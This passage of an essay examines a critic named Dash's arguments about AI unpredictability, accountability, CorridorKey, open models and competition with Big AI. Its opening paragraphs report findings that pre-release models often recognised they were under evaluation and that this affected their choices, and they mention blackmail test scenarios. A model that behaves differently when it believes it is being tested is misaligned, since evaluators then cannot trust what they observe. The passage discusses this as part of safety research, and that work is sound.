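Dash says that nobody can debug these systems "through a logical, socratic process", but much of this work fits that description. The researchers reproduced a fault, weighed rival explanations, changed the training and looked for the fault elsewhere. They could not trace it through the program step by step. They admit that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tried. They are more like a doctor whose treatment did well in trials than a programmer who has found the faulty line. Anthropic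 was also testing its own products, mostly older models.

Tests of this kind assume that a model behaves the same way under test as in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 often considered that it might be under evaluation. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic found internal signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The auditor of a billing assistant can largely avoid the problem by using questions from real customers, but no responsible developer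 would test a model by giving it a real chance to blackmail someone.

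## Accountability: who controls AI, and what Dash proposes instead

Dash's fifth premise, that unpredictable systems serve people who exploit the vulnerable, depends on a comparison with abuse. Dash wrote that narcissists and abusers keep changing their responses in order to control their victims, who live "in a constant state of fear and anticipation" about how they will next have to react.

The comparison fails as an account of motive. An abuser's power depends on his victim being unable to predict him, so he has a reason to stay erratic. An AI company has the opposite incentive, because businesses will pay more for a model they can rely on. And when a busy server causes a rounding difference that changes an answer, nobody chose the change or gains from it.

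Whether or not it is intended, the variation leaves users in a weak position. Someone whose job depends on a chatbot has to check everything and takes the blame for any mistake she misses. The usual remedy is a warranty or a liability law, but Dash's advice in 2023 included "don't debate", which would not help anyone get either one.

Dash described a closer match in October 2026, when he complained that people on TikTok and other platforms write "unalive" instead of "kill" or "die" because they believe an algorithm will punish the plain words. Many have never found out whether it will, and he suspects that some are censoring themselves over limits that don't exist. They are guessing what a powerful company wants and adjusting their speech in advance, much as an abuser's victim does. But even a perfectly consistent filter, one that hid every post containing any of 50 banned words, would cause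 the same anxious guessing if the company kept the list secret.

Consistency doesn't guarantee fair treatment either. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme spread a benefit recipient's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and looked for fortnights in which the average exceeded what the person had reported. A student who earned $13,000 in a summer job would appear to have earned $500 every fortnight, including those in which she correctly reported nothing. The calculation was consistent, but people had to disprove the resulting debts themselves, often with years-old payslips, until a court case led the government to concede that the method was unlawful.

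Accountability means that the people a system affects can find out what it does, object to it, and hold its makers responsible. Predictable behaviour helps people find out what a system does, but it doesn't give them a right to object. Engineers could therefore fully meet Dash's 2023 demand without resolving his political complaint. His later proposals are mostly about who owns AI and on what terms.

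### Six criteria for "good" AI

In May 2025 Dash remarked that critics of AI seldom describe what they would like to see, and offered six criteria of his own:

- Consent: creators agree to the use of their work in training, and share any revenue if those are the terms.
- No hallucination: the system avoids false answers, perhaps by not using an LLM at all, or clearly labels the ones likely to be false.
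- Low energy use: the makers disclose how much energy training and use require, and encourage simpler tools such as ordinary search where those will do.
- True open source: the makers give outsiders real transparency, beyond publishing the weights.
- Community leadership: a workers' cooperative, a university, a nonprofit or the contributors themselves own and govern the system.
- Accessibility: people can use it across devices, countries and disabilities, and for longer than "until the VC money runs out".

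Dash's list does not include repeatability. A cooperative could train a chatbot on donated text, run it on solar power, publish everything, and still get a different answer each time it asked the same question. The omission is striking because in 2023 Dash reduced his advice to technologists to one simple demand, for systems they could reason about.

Open weights alone would restore some of what Dash asked for, because anyone who runs a model on their own machines can keep the same version for years and turn off the random choice of words. He wants more because outsiders who see only the weights can't check what went into a model or whether its makers had permission to use that material.

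The criteria can also conflict. Asking for consent reduces the text available for training, and a model trained on less text may produce more made-up claims. Dash called the list partly a thought exercise and did not rank its items, so it gives little guidance to a developer who can satisfy only four of them.

### CorridorKey

A year later Dash thought he had found an example. *(One) Good AI Is Here* (Dash, 2026) praises CorridorKey, a program that separates actors from the green screen behind them so editors can replace the background. Niko Pueringer, a co-founder of the video studio Corridor Digital, built it although he is not a software developer. His studio was making a show that needed hundreds of such shots.

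The difficulty lies at the edges. Where a strand of hair crosses the screen, the camera records a mixture of hair and green in a single pixel. The recorded colour is

C = αF + (1 − α)B

where F is the true colour of the hair, B is the colour of the screen, and α is the share of the pixel that the hair covers, from 0 to 1. An editor needs F and α to place the hair in front of something else. A colour consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the formula provides three equations. But even an editor who knows the exact green of the screen has four unknowns, the three numbers in F and α itself. Many combinations fit, and the program has to make an informed guess.

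A program can't learn to guess well from real footage, because nobody knows the correct colour and transparency of each pixel. AI Central's *The Artisan’s Advantage* describes how Pueringer and his colleagues generated scenes by computer instead, so that they knew these values. Their software produced thousands of scenes by varying the objects, materials, lighting and camera. During training, Pueringer placed the network's results over random colours. A trace of green left in the hair shows up against orange but not against green, so the network learned to remove it.

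The evidence that CorridorKey works is favourable but informal. Pueringer showed colleagues finished shots without telling them he had used the program, and none noticed. Dash says professionals who tried an early version found it often performed about as well as some of the best commercial tools. Digital Production's *Beeble adds CorridorKey green screen model* (2026) advises editors to test it on their own footage before they rely on it for work with a deadline.

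Pueringer released the program for free. Its guide, *CorridorKey*, called for a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, which few home computers have. Within days, volunteers had made the program easier to use and adapted it to less powerful computers. On a laptop, one tester took twenty minutes to process 115 frames, less than five seconds of film. Pueringer had offered to publish the training data if enough people asked, and two weeks after the launch he announced that he would. Dash also liked that the program sends nothing back to its makers and doesn't even collect an email address.

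Dash's strongest claim for CorridorKey is that it is "trained entirely with data that were consensually gathered," but the project's own documentation contradicts this. According to CorridorKey's *The Neural Network*, the image is first processed by Hiera, a network developed by Meta that had already been trained on ImageNet before it was trained on Corridor's own green-screen scenes. ImageNet is a research collection whose standard version has more than a million photographs. Its makers found them through internet search engines and didn't ask the photographers.

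The licence conflicts with the open-source criterion. Editors may use CorridorKey on paid work, but nobody may resell it or offer it as a paid online service without Corridor's agreement. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition Dash had recommended in 2025, requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose. Dash foresaw the objection and called it "a distinction without a difference", since anyone could rebuild the tool from what Pueringer had shared. But the restriction matters to companies. Beeble, a cloud service, offers CorridorKey under a direct licence from Corridor, and its $19 monthly plan covers nine minutes of video. The licence protects the creators' right to say no, in the spirit of Dash's first criterion, but falls short of his fourth.

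Pueringer also had help from tools made by the companies Dash opposes. He used a popular commercial AI tool to build the training software, and his guide suggests that beginners download Google's Antigravity, a programming assistant, to get CorridorKey running. The finished program doesn't depend on such tools, but Pueringer, who was not a programmer, might never have completed it without them.

Dash concludes that the bad behaviour of Big AI, his name for the few large companies that dominate the field, is a choice. He asks why the biggest companies in the world can't make AI responsibly if a small studio can. One answer is that a computer can generate perfect training examples for a green-screen tool, because the rules for mixing colours are known, but it can't generate the facts of medicine or history that way. People had to write those facts down, and a developer who wants their consent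 has to ask them. The example of an image tool also doesn't show whether the harms are intrinsic to LLMs, a question Dash had raised himself.

He also sees the tool's narrowness as a virtue, because a program with one job will never encourage a child to self-harm, as he says ChatGPT does. That is true, and an editor can see at once when a shot has gone wrong. But people value chatbots largely because one program can handle thousands of small jobs that nobody would build a separate tool for.

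Language models trained on permitted text are a harder test. In 2025 a group led by the nonprofit EleutherAI released Comma, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. It performed about as well as Meta's Llama models of the same size from 2023. The same year, Swiss universities released Apertus, documented its training data and methods, and excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling. An opt-out is weaker than consent because it treats silence as permission. An open licence comes closer, though an author who chose one in 2010 was unlikely to be thinking of chatbots. Developers can therefore build a working LLM with much more respect for authors' wishes, but neither of these models matched the leading ones of its day.

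### From scolding users to competing for them

In November 2025 Dash answered a blogger who had written that nobody wanted AI in the Firefox browser. In *I know you don’t want them to want AI, but…* (Dash, 2025), he repeats his point that many people choose to use AI, putting the number at hundreds of millions. He compared them with the users of Internet Explorer twenty years earlier, who put up with poor security and constant pop-up ads. Firefox's supporters won many of them over by offering a safer browser that also had tabs. Dash wanted Mozilla, which makes Firefox, to add a button that turns off all AI features and to promote Firefox as the best AI browser for people who hate Big AI.

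In August 2026 Dash argued that shame can't stop these companies because they have already allowed for it in their business plans, and an embarrassed user is worth as much to them as a proud one. People who are half-ashamed of using Facebook still use it. The #DeleteUber campaign scared Uber's leaders for a while, but most people soon forgot they were supposed to be angry.

These cases don't prove that shame has no effect. AI use grew while critics scolded, but it might have grown faster without them, and Dash concedes that the stigma has been fairly effective among people in the arts. The Uber example suggests that shame works when people can easily switch to something else. A passenger who deleted the app could order a Lyft, whereas someone who left Facebook lost touch with relatives. This supports Dash's main point that critics need to offer people alternatives.

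In June, Dash imagined "a lot of different little AIs from little responsible players" instead of a single rival to ChatGPT, in *Maybe it's time for lots of little indie AIs to take over* (Dash, 2026). He suspected that many such tools already existed, unnoticed outside their niches, but named only CorridorKey. Eight days later, *How we’ll fight the platform war against Big AI* (Dash, 2026) set out four tactics and rated the progress of each.

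| Tactic | How it would work | Dash's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Open interfaces | People reach AI models through community-built apps, so the AI companies don't control the software they work in | Good |
| Easy switching | Software moves between providers to cut costs or improve results, so any company is replaceable | Good |
| Free models | Organisations shift work to models that cost only the price of running a server, which hurts Big AI's income | Okay; still too clumsy for most people |
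| Public anger | Makers of alternatives treat critics' objections as legitimate and design around them | Tough |

Free models are only useful in this plan if they are good enough. Dash thinks they trail the best paid ones by about six months, a pattern he calls "frontier minus six". Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't easily train a model for a test they haven't seen, so the longer gap may be closer to what users would notice.

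These models don't meet his criteria just by being free. Dash calls them non-commercial, but many of the strongest come from companies, such as Alibaba, which makes Qwen. A company can publish a model's weights without having asked any writer for permission. Dash could defend the free models as a stopgap that weakens Big AI until better ones arrive. But none of his four tactics would pay for the expensive part, which is training a large model on text whose authors had agreed.

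Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian who blogs about learning and technology, found Dash's advice to get angry less useful than the rest. He also replied that the fight is not specifically about AI. He argued that companies such as Microsoft, Google and X were already platforms, and that the public had mostly given in to them before they began pushing AI. His point about platforms fits Google, which can put its AI in front of anyone who uses its search engine or its phones. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, since both became powerful through their models. If Downes is right, though, a community that builds an excellent small AI will still have to reach people through somebody else's app store.

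### AI as "normal technology"

In 2023 Dash counted LLMs among "purported technologies", but by October 2025 he was writing that "it's just tech". *The Majority AI View* (Dash, 2025) claims that most people in technical jobs think that LLMs are useful, but that the hype, the forced adoption and the contempt for criticism make it hard to concentrate on their legitimate uses. Dash said these people wanted AI treated as a "normal technology", a phrase he took from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

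Narayanan and Kapoor meant something more specific by "normal technology" than Dash does. In their 2025 essay they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to spread through the economy, and they rejected the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. Dash uses the phrase mainly to demand that AI face the same scepticism and controls as any other product. His two positions are compatible if "normal" describes how people should judge AI and not how well it behaves, since a normal product can still fail an engineering test. But he no longer says that LLMs fall outside technology altogether, and he now takes for granted that they have good uses.

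Dash reports that "virtually 100%" of the tech experts he talks to hold the majority view. People are more likely to confide in a well-known critic if they agree with him, so his contacts are a poor sample. He adds that many workers keep quiet for fear of damaging their careers. That may be true, but it would also explain away any lack of public support. An anonymous survey avoids that problem. In one that the programming site Stack Overflow published in July 2025, with about 49,000 respondents, 84% used AI tools in their work or planned to. About 60% viewed the tools favourably, while 46% distrusted the accuracy of the answers and 33% trusted it. Many developers evidently use the tools while doubting them, as Dash says. But the survey doesn't support his claim of near-unanimity, and it had no question about whether companies were forcing AI on everyone.

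Dash objects to Big AI but still uses its LLMs. In July 2026 he released a free file of instructions for using a tool such as Claude to write or review business documents. It turns his earlier writing advice into five tests, such as whether the author has considered the audience and whether the formatting is overdone. He had already used the file for some time, and described it as the same kind of tool as a spelling checker. An erratic assistant does little harm here because the author checks the result.

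Dash has said much less about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In his June 2026 post on small AIs, he wrote that the Trump administration officials who decided to suspend access to Anthropic's newest product had investments in competing companies. He said this made it impossible to judge the actual risks, "since no one involved is an honest broker." In October he accused tech tycoons of "boasting about how they're going to cause the end of the world".

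Neither remark addresses how likely such a disaster is. A conflict of interest is a good reason to distrust somebody's word, but the person may still be right, and researchers who sell no AI can examine the same models. That likelihood also matters for Dash's own plan, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its servers, but once it has published the weights, nobody can recall every copy. This hardly matters for a green-screen tool, but it would matter a great deal if a model with dangerous abilities were available to everyone six months after the first company built one.
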